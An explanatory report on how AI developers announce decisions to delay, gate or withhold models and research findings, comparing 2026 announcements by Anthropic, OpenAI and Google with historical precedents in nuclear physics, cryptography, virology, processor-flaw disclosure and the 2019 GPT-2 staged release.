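# How AI Developers Communicate Decisions to Restrict or Delay a Release

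## What a release restriction is and why it is hard to explain

A release restriction is an AI developer's decision to delay a model, limit who may use it, or not publish it at all. A model here means a trained AI system, such as those behind chatbots and coding tools. Developers may restrict a model because they fear that somebody will misuse it, or because they have seen behaviour in tests that they cannot yet control. They may also worry about theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever has the weights can run it. Developers face the same choice with research results, because they can discover something with their models that they would rather not publish.

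Between late September and early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading American developers, each announced at least one decision to restrict or delay a release. They used blog posts, a chief executive's essay, remarks to newspapers and a joint statement. In each case, most of the audience could not examine the evidence.

### Kinds of restriction

The simplest release restriction is a delay. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, from November to January. The change covered only the next generation of models, and customers kept access to the current ones (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and researchers together on AI policy, distinguishes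 delays by what ends them: safeguards being ready, a date announced in advance (a "timed" release), or an outside trigger such as a rival nearing the same result (an "evented" release). Anthropic's delay combines the first two, because it has a target month but the company said it might extend the pause if its safety and security work was not far enough along by January.

In a staged release, a developer publishes successively larger or less limited versions of a model and studies what happens between releases. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a text-predicting model it released in four sizes between February and November 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

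Gated access lets only approved users, or users of a monitored service, run the model. On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October.

A developer can also limit its internal use of a model. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Outsiders would see no change in any product.

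A withheld finding is a research result whose method or details stay secret, though its existence may be public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery.

The last type of restriction is full withholding. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

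A "withheld" model is withheld from the public, but its developer may still use it. The cryptographic weaknesses came to light while Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies have debated whether to reserve future models for internal work. An Anthropic spokesperson raised an objection with Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

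The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp, so a speaker has some freedom in choosing the label. Google's restriction lasted 13 days. The news report of 30 September described a company withholding a model over safety concerns. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), published by Google the same day, presented a launch, with the model "rolling out soon". A second post by Kavukcuoglu announced general access. Neither description is false, but someone who read only the news report would have had a quite different idea of what Google had decided from someone who read only Google's posts.

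### Secret evidence and an interested speaker

An AI developer often cannot show the evidence for a restriction the way a carmaker can show the faulty part behind a recall, because publishing the evidence would enable the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. For example, the most convincing proof that a cipher is weak is a working attack on it, but publishing the attack would let anyone use it.

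Partial disclosure also carries risks. In a hypothetical case from Partnership on AI, a research group decides its work is too dangerous to publish in full but misjudges which parts are harmless, and a student rebuilds the system from the published parts. Partnership on AI also points out that a developer looking for people who could reduce a danger may have to announce that the danger exists, which "in itself might be a dangerous thing to make known". For example, a rival who learns that an attack exists knows that looking for it is worth the money.

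A second reason restrictions are hard to explain is that the developer may gain from announcing them. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release also implies that it is very powerful. Partnership on AI lists among its worrying scenarios a company that adopts an overly restrictive release policy in the name of responsibility when its real aim is to protect intellectual property. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the opening of the market when it announced its training delay. This does not show that investors rewarded the delay, because it is only one morning's price, Amodei's essay also proposed legislation, and rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough had been circulating all weekend. But the rise makes it harder to assume that a delay must hurt the company announcing it.

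A restriction can hurt the developer. A competitor may use the pause to launch a similar system without the safeguards, which is another of Partnership on AI's scenarios. Whether the developer is harmed matters a great deal to outsiders, because that harm is one of the few substitutes for evidence they aren't allowed to see.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act whose burden a sincere party can bear more easily than an insincere one, which makes the act evidence of sincerity. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that weak actors have an incentive to pretend to be strong, so talk reveals little, but parties who care less about an issue will not accept a large loss over it. Accepting such a loss therefore distinguishes the parties who care more. Scholars of conflict between states also use the idea because, according to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, bad outcomes including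 war can follow when nobody can send a credible signal.

A sacrifice makes a signal credible only if a developer that is pretending would lose more by it than a sincere one. A developer whose new data centre is running two months late, for example, can announce a two-month pause for safety and lose nothing, while a developer with its machines ready would lose two months of work. The two announcements look alike from outside. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without performing the act it stands for. The paper adds that a signal's meaning can vary with context and shift over time as people respond to bad incentives.

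By this standard, Anthropic's recent signals vary in strength. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This claim comes from the party whose sincerity is in question, so it is only about as credible as the outside evidence for it. The transfer of more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work is a stronger signal, because it takes people away from the company's main business and those employees would know if it had not happened. The 14-day limit is weaker. Amodei wants a general waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is trying out at most a quarter of the lower figure. Outsiders also cannot see whether the company keeps to the limit unless they have access to its internal work. Anthropic has begun giving embedded evaluators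 from outside the company access like an employee's, and they could in principle check.

Costly signals can also conflict with the secrecy that prompted them. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a brief on how governments and companies can credibly reveal their intentions in AI, warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security. It also acknowledges that signals are sometimes noisy enough to confuse part of the audience.

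### Who is listening

Part of that noise comes from the number of audiences. One announcement reaches at least six, and they need different things from it.

Users need to know whether a product they rely on will change and when they can have the new one. Researchers want much more, including test results, methods, and enough access to repeat the work. A system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, partly meets these needs. A safety framework, a published policy on which test results call for which safeguards or delays, also helps because readers can compare the decision with a rule the company wrote beforehand. A company's policies can also affect researchers' own work. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that Anthropic retreated from one such policy in June 2026.

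Journalists need a statement of the decision that stays accurate when shortened to a headline, and the name of someone outside the company who can confirm it. Without these, they face an information vacuum, in which people know that something is being withheld but have no authoritative account of it. The weekend before Amodei's essay came close to this. Rumours spread that Anthropic had learned to defeat encryption, the company had confirmed nothing, and some experts dismissed the claims as overblown.

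Investors want to know what a restriction does to sales, costs and legal risk, and they trade before anyone has explained it. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of cybersecurity firms soared as warnings about encryption piled up.

Governments may need the secret details to judge whether to act, but people at risk usually don't. If a bank depends on a weak cipher, its customers may never have used an AI model, and either they or the bank need to be told what to do and by when. In software security, this is handled through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. Partnership on AI explains that this routine transfers badly to much of AI because a software bug has an owner, such as Microsoft or Apple, who can fix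 it, while realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no one is responsible for fixing.

These needs conflict when a single text has to meet them all. A bank customer should hear that there is no immediate threat, but the engineer who must replace the bank's encryption should hear that the work is urgent. Both messages can be true because replacing encryption takes years.

### Confusion and mistrust

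These announcements can cause confusion or mistrust. Confusion is a wrong belief about what the developer decided or how dangerous the restricted technology is, while mistrust is doubt about the developer's motive or competence. Either can occur without the other.

Coverage of Anthropic's delay could mislead even readers who fully trusted Amodei, because news reports differed on what he had delayed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly described it as a delay to training. A CNN story by Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, said the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Nolan's headline also referred to a release, although the article was about training. Reports of OpenAI's decision differed too. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release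 following widespread security worries*, wrote that GPT-6.1 Astra "likely faces delays", while others reported that the company had shelved it.

The critic Olle Häggström understands the 14-day promise but mistrusts it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes it word for word and calls it "so lame I can hardly find words for it". A clearer announcement would not have won him over, because he wants a different decision.

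Another objection fits under neither heading. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) had the facts right, thought OpenAI had decided well and gave it credit for taking its duty seriously. But he worried that a private company had the decision to make, a concern OpenAI could not resolve by improving its wording or its record.

Confusion and mistrust need different remedies. A company can clear up confusion by using plain words, but it needs evidence to address mistrust. Sometimes the mistrust is correct, and a company that persuades people to believe an exaggerated warning gains their trust but leaves them worse informed.

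### How far an announcement should move a listener

A small calculation shows how much evidence a bare announcement provides. The figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them. A listener expects the danger to be real in 50 of 100 hypothetical situations where a company might announce a restriction. If the danger is real, the company announces a restriction with probability 0.9. If it is not, the company still announces one with probability 0.6, through honest error, excess caution or a wish for attention. An outside reviewer then examines the evidence and confirms the danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not.

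| Stage | Cases with a real danger | Cases without | Chance that the danger is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any news | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| The company announces a restriction | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| The reviewer confirms | 36 | 3 | 92% |

The announcement moves the listener only from 50% to 60%, because companies in this example often announce restrictions even when there is no real danger. The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the company (0.9 to 0.6) and 8 for the reviewer (0.8 to 0.1). Multiplying the listener's starting odds of 1 to 1 by both ratios gives 12 to 1, or 92%.

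A costly signal changes the same ratio. If the restriction were so expensive that companies without a real danger announced it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, the announcement alone would raise the listener's confidence that the danger is real to 90%.

The multiplication assumes that the two signals are independent given the truth, meaning that whether or not the danger is real, the company's announcement does not itself make the reviewer more likely to agree. A reviewer who simply repeats the company breaks this assumption completely and would confirm all 75 announcements, so belief would stay at 60%. If the reviewer repeats the company half the time, at random, and does honest work the other half, belief reaches only about 71%. In practice the dependence could be subtler, for instance when the company chooses which files the reviewer sees.

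If an independent reviewer does not confirm the warning, belief in it falls to 25%, well below where it started. An honest check is therefore riskier for a company that knows its warning is inflated than for one that believes it, so inviting the check is itself fairly good evidence that the company believes its warning.

### What coordination can mean

Proposals to "coordinate" announcements can refer to four arrangements, and they do different things to the numbers above.

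Companies can coordinate their announcements, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint statement. This reduces confusion because journalists have one text to report instead of two that differ. But a second company's signature doesn't corroborate the first company's claim unless the two discovered the same kind of weakness separately, and for now the public has only their word that they did.

A company can coordinate with a government. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Officials could act as reviewers because they can demand evidence that the public will never see, but they also have their own interests. In the statement the White House circulated alongside the companies' text, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to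 America's "commercial leadership" as well as to its security. An official who wants the industry to prosper is not neutral, though he may still be right about the threat.

Outside experts come closest to providing independent confirmation, which is a check by people who have seen the evidence and do not answer to the developer. Partnership on AI has suggested a standing pool of specialists, bound by non-disclosure agreements, who would advise on difficult publication decisions. The agreements would let the experts see secret material, but would also have to let them disagree in public. Otherwise, listeners could not infer anything from the experts' silence.

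A company also has to coordinate internally, because the people who ran the tests and the person who speaks for the company describe the same decision. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills about unreleased models, and researchers and employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A company could respond by keeping its staff quiet, which would make its account more uniform but give outsiders less reason to believe it.

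## Earlier cases in physics, cryptography, virology and software security

Scientists and engineers withheld dangerous results long before AI developers existed. Physicists did so just before the Second World War, without government backing or an established way to tell each other what they were doing.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In January 1939, news reached New York that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question. The historian Weart reconstructed these events in *Scientists with a secret* from the participants' papers and later interviews.

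Szilard had already proposed a similar pact in Britain in the mid-1930s and taken out a secret patent on his ideas, and leading physicists suspected that he was after money. In New York, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the later proposal with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

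By the end of March, after Germany had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Szilard's circle had a workable plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until everyone was sure that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two prominent British physicists offered support. The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, the most important group missing.

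Szilard had handled the French badly. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot that some physicists might want to restrict publication, and that he would send a cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped and published their finding that fission releases neutrons. When a firm request did arrive, it was signed by Victor Weisskopf, another refugee, rather than by Fermi or Bohr. By then the French had also learned of an American news release about the Washington group's work, and a second release wrongly described the French result as confirming that work. The Washington group had seen a harmless kind of neutron that emerges seconds after fission. Joliot's team called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late. Szilard corrected the misunderstanding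 the next day, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

The press error was only part of Joliot's reason for refusing. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to those who broke it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a letter that an American had sent to the *Physical Review* before all the other Americans joined. Weart's version is better supported, since he quotes the cables. The next French paper, on 22 April, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

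A year later, physicists began withholding papers one at a time. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a reactor. At Columbia, a senior colleague asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

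In mid-1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee of physicists, who cleared the harmless ones for publication and withheld the rest. (The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April, Weart to about June.) Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists who had not yet established a reputation. These offers addressed what academics lose by not publishing. An AI company that holds back a model loses sales, which a dated acknowledgement does not replace.

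According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. The physicists withheld particular results but could not keep the withholding itself secret. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications and added that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

### Cryptography and the NSA, 1977 to 1982

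The physicists censored themselves. In the 1970s, a government agency wanted academic cryptographers to do the same, but at first the cryptographers could not tell whether they were hearing from the agency itself.

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, received a letter warning that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The work at stake included research related to public-key cryptography by Martin Hellman and others at Stanford, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The letter's writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the IEEE went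 ahead, and that professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. The government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

In a second case, the restriction clearly came from the government. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not tell him why, how long the order would last, or how he could appeal. After widely reported protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

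The two sides then discussed the problem in a nine-member study group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980. Its members were mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. Its members had not sought security clearances, which might have let them find out. The group proposed instead that authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author could publish regardless of the committee's advice.

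Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA objected to two, and all parties were satisfied with how those objections were resolved. That is a good record, but it excludes papers that were never submitted. The NSA worried that one "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

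Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, mostly colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and few of those papers caused trouble. The reviewing agency also used and understood cryptography. AI research is a far larger field, so reviewing its papers the same way looks hopeless. Reviewing releases of the most powerful models is more realistic because only a handful of companies make them. But a reviewer would need to be as technically competent as the NSA and more forthcoming than the Patent Office was with Davida.

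### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

By the autumn of 2011, two teams of virologists had written papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. The US government, which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, what the journals should publish.

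The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the board's recommendation on 20 December 2011, in a press statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013). The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The NIH added that the government was working on a secure way to give those details to researchers with a legitimate need. The recommendation was not binding, but both journals held the papers, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted.

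The board's members explained their reasoning in *Science* on 31 January, six weeks later. They called the risk "of unusually high magnitude" and their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. By then the World Health Organization (WHO) had said it was "deeply concerned" about possible consequences of the research but insisted that the work continue. The researchers had also announced a 60-day pause.

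In February the WHO brought together 22 people, including some directly involved in the work, who read the full and the redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction would not work. The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could fill in the gaps, and there was not enough time to build the promised channel for sharing the details. They preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and a plan to explain to the public why the studies mattered and should be published.

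The board met again at the end of March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. Most members thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought Fouchier's mutations did. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health and would cooperate less on flu.

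The board had fair grounds for changing its mind, because the authors had revised and clarified their papers and officials had presented new data. But some of those data were not public, and officials made part of the case in a classified briefing, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had responded to evidence or to pressure. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the NIH accepted the new advice on 20 April, while the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. Both papers were out by the end of June.

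The dispute has attracted attention in AI, as the title of Partnership on AI's *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020) suggests. The NIH spoke of controlled access before anyone had a way to provide it, and in March the board was still calling for one. AI developers have an advantage here because they can offer gated access to a model on their own servers without giving users a copy. They lose this advantage when they withhold a finding, because anyone who reads the method can take it away, as with the virologists' work.

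### How coordinated disclosure works

Software companies deal with dangerous knowledge so often that they have a routine for it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the roles and phases. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped to coordinate such cases for three decades. A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product, with enough detail to reproduce it. If the vendor does not answer, or many vendors are involved, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
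2. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. The vendor develops and tests a fix, and the finder confirms that it works.
4. The parties agree on a publication date. Until then they are under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. They bring the date forward if they learn that attackers are already using the flaw.
5. The finder, the vendor and any coordinator publish advisories together, explaining the flaw and how to get the fix. Users then install it.

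In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, submitted to the US Senate, CERT/CC's Manion (2018) set out the order of notification: the makers of the faulty part, then the companies that build it into their products, and in rare cases the operators of critical services. Manion considered the procedure largely solved for one finder and one vendor, but unsolved when there are many vendors. Each added party or week makes a leak more likely, but a vendor who is told late has no fix ready when the flaw is made public.

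### Spectre and Meltdown, January 2018

The processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown strained this routine badly. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early, a technique called speculative execution. This leaves traces in the processor's fast memory that an attacker can use to work out passwords or encryption keys belonging to other programs. Almost every computer maker had a stake in the fix.

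Project Zero, Google's security research team, told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre in June 2017. This started a 90-day notice period, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*, but the embargo lasted about six months. Few people knew about the flaws during that time. Project Zero mentioned in its email that it had not told the rest of Google, but the chipmakers missed that line, and Google's own incident responders learned of the flaws about 45 days late, one of them said in a conference talk reported by TechTarget (2018). The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said in a talk covered by eWeek that some Linux kernel maintainers had heard only rumours by late October. In early December a team in Graz, Austria, independently found one of the flaws and waited nine days for Intel to answer, according to a report by The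 Verge quoted in Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*.

By then outsiders could see that something unusual was happening, because Linux developers write and discuss their code in public. In December LWN, a news site about Linux, examined a set of 51 changes that separated the memory of the operating system's core from that of ordinary programs. Very experienced people were rushing the work, and a matching set was under way for ARM's chips, which most phones use. LWN concluded that the work looked like a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline".

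On 26 December an AMD engineer, Lendacky (2017), gave away more by posting a change that switched off the new protection for AMD's processors. Lendacky explained that they do not allow the memory references in question, "including speculative references", which pointed to the mechanism. Another developer, Hansen (2017), replied that this was a wide class of issues and that he would rather not write into the code that one vendor "has never and will never be affected".

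On 2 January the technology news site The Register reported a "fundamental design flaw" in Intel's chips. Slashdot's *'Kernel Memory Leaking' Intel Processor Design Flaw Forces Linux, Windows Redesign* quoted the story. The companies had planned to make public statements on 9 January, but they made them on 3 January instead and contradicted each other.

Intel denied that a "bug" or "flaw" unique to its products was to blame and described the affected devices as "operating as designed". Other makers' chips were also vulnerable, so the problem was not unique to Intel, but most people would call a design that leaks passwords a flaw. ARM acknowledged that some of its chips were affected and said it was working with Intel and AMD on a fix. AMD denied that its chips were vulnerable, while Google listed AMD among the affected makers, according to Slashdot's *Google's Project Zero Team Discovered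 Critical CPU Flaw Last Year*. The confusion arose partly because people were discussing several flaws as if they were one. AMD's chips resisted Meltdown, the flaw that the Linux changes blocked, but not Spectre. With the facts unclear to investors, Intel's shares closed down 3% and AMD's rose 5%, Fortune (2018) reported.

On 4 January, Fortune (2018) reported that US-CERT, the US government's computer security group, had suggested replacing the affected processors, which industry experts called unfeasible. The companies had given the government little chance to prepare. According to MeriTalk's coverage of the hearing, Senator John Thune said only IBM reported having contacted the government before the disclosure. One engineer told All About Circuits that many engineers were still testing their patches when the story broke. Some of the fixes stopped computers from starting, and one for Windows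 7 let any user read the memory it should have protected. Manion attributed such failures to the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, the lack of lead time.

Even so, Manion judged the process "reasonably successful", since competitors cooperated and large providers protected many users at once. He complained that the vendors had worried too much about leaks and too little about surprise, and he thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this big. Microsoft had a programme that warned some governments five days ahead, but this story broke six days before the planned date, so a warning on that schedule would have come too late.

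### Dangers that no vendor can patch

Coordinated disclosure works because the details of a flaw need to stay secret only until users have installed the fix. After that, the details can do little harm. The five steps apply almost unchanged to some AI problems. For example, if somebody finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards, the developer can repair them.

Usually no single party can remove the danger created by a general capability. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in other people's software. Its developer can restrict the model, but cannot repair all the vulnerable software or stop a competitor from training a similar model. The software has thousands of owners, most of whom do not know they are at risk. The developer can use a delay to warn some of them, but even if it sets a release date, it cannot honestly say when the danger will end.

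The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 fall between these cases, and Spectre is the closest precedent. People can replace a weak cipher but must do so in many products, just as most of the processor flaws needed new chips for a complete fix. So the order of notification still makes sense. Long embargoes also cause the same trouble, which probably gets worse as the list of people to warn grows.

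Defensive work is also hard to hide, whether or not anyone is responsible for the problem. Linux developers had to post code to protect their users, and when physicists withheld papers, their journals had fewer to publish. An AI developer that postpones a launch, moves staff to security work or briefs officials leaves similar traces. It therefore needs an accurate statement, agreed with its partners, from the day the visible work begins. Intel and its partners had about six months to agree on a statement, but when the story broke six days early, they gave the public different answers about whose chips were affected.

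## GPT-2 and the first public dispute, 2019

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Unlike Intel and its partners a year earlier, it chose the date, had no partners who could contradict it, and had outsiders comment on drafts of the text. Even so, within a day newspapers were attributing to OpenAI a claim that its announcement did not contain.

### The announcement

OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. It had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages solely to predict the next word. A model that does this well can also write. Given an opening, it adds a likely next word, then another, and can continue for a page or more. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI showcased a news story the model wrote about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) also acknowledged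 that the model needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI published a technical paper along with the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training text. It feared that people would use a large model to write misleading news, impersonate others, post abusive or fake content on social media, and automate spam.

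Later in the post, OpenAI gave a second reason. It expected safety concerns to increasingly limit what it published, and it wanted researchers to start working out how to handle such cases. It called the decision "an experiment" and said, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit who did so first and gain time for discussion. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. Dario Amodei, who announced Anthropic's training delay in 2026, co-wrote the post.

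Selected journalists received the news early in an embargoed email, according to The Next Web. At least two outlets also tried the model. The Guardian entered the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and got a plausible continuation, as BetaNews' *Fake news* recounted. WIRED entered "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got political conspiracy theories, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). Reporters could confirm from these trials that the model wrote fluently, but could not learn whether anybody would misuse it.

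### "Too dangerous to release"

The Guardian's headline, which survives in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, attributed that judgement to the model's creators. The next day, The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) kept the attribution but dropped "may be". WIRED's *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public* omitted both. OpenAI had written of malicious applications, but the BBC's headline, *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (Lee, 2019), applied the word to the AI itself. TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of ‘malicious applications’* accurately reported the decision and used OpenAI's own wording.

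OpenAI did not write "too dangerous to release" in its announcement or in its follow-ups of May and August. Someone there may have used the phrase with a reporter, but the published remarks were milder. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that people have to experiment with a model to learn what it can do, and that many outsiders were better than OpenAI at thinking up malicious uses. The Next Web reported that OpenAI later said on the record that it was not completely sure GPT-2 was safe, but had not meant to suggest it knew the model to be dangerous. Its concern was more with text generators in general.

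The headlines did have some basis in OpenAI's post. Its second paragraph stated without qualification that OpenAI was withholding the model because of concerns about malicious use, but OpenAI didn't explain how unsure it was until most of the way through a long text. The Next Web also blamed the email to journalists, half of which was about one system and half about the ethics of releasing any such system. A reporter who can fit only one of those into a headline will probably choose the more dramatic one. OpenAI could have opened both the post and the email with something like "we don't know whether this model is dangerous and want time to find out."

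The phrase "too dangerous" then shaped the argument. The researcher Delip Rao complained to The Verge (2019) that the words had been "casually thrown out", as if OpenAI had used them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more careful, calling the headline overwrought but the model's text "astoundingly humanlike". When OpenAI released the full model nine months later, the phrase still appeared in headlines, including The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) and Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019).

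### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had not announced a staged release of GPT-2 in February, though the model is now the standard example of one. MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a revised stance that OpenAI adopted in May. The dates below come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode.

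| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | It feared misuse of the larger versions and was unsure of its decision |
| May | 355 million | This version was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train one like it |
| August | 774 million | Readers found the text almost as credible as a newspaper's, and detecting it was hard |
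| November | about 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" so far |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those figures.)

In May, OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions with outside partners, four of which it eventually named. Cornell University studied how readers judge machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, so OpenAI published a legal template in August to spare others the work.

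OpenAI also wrote in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or signs of misuse changed its mind. By November, other groups had published larger models, but OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule to give researchers a complete test case of a staged release. This explanation was candid, since by then the restriction no longer kept a model of that size from anyone and served mainly to set an example.

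### The objections

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He reported two main complaints from academics who work on language: the model was nothing special, and OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype.

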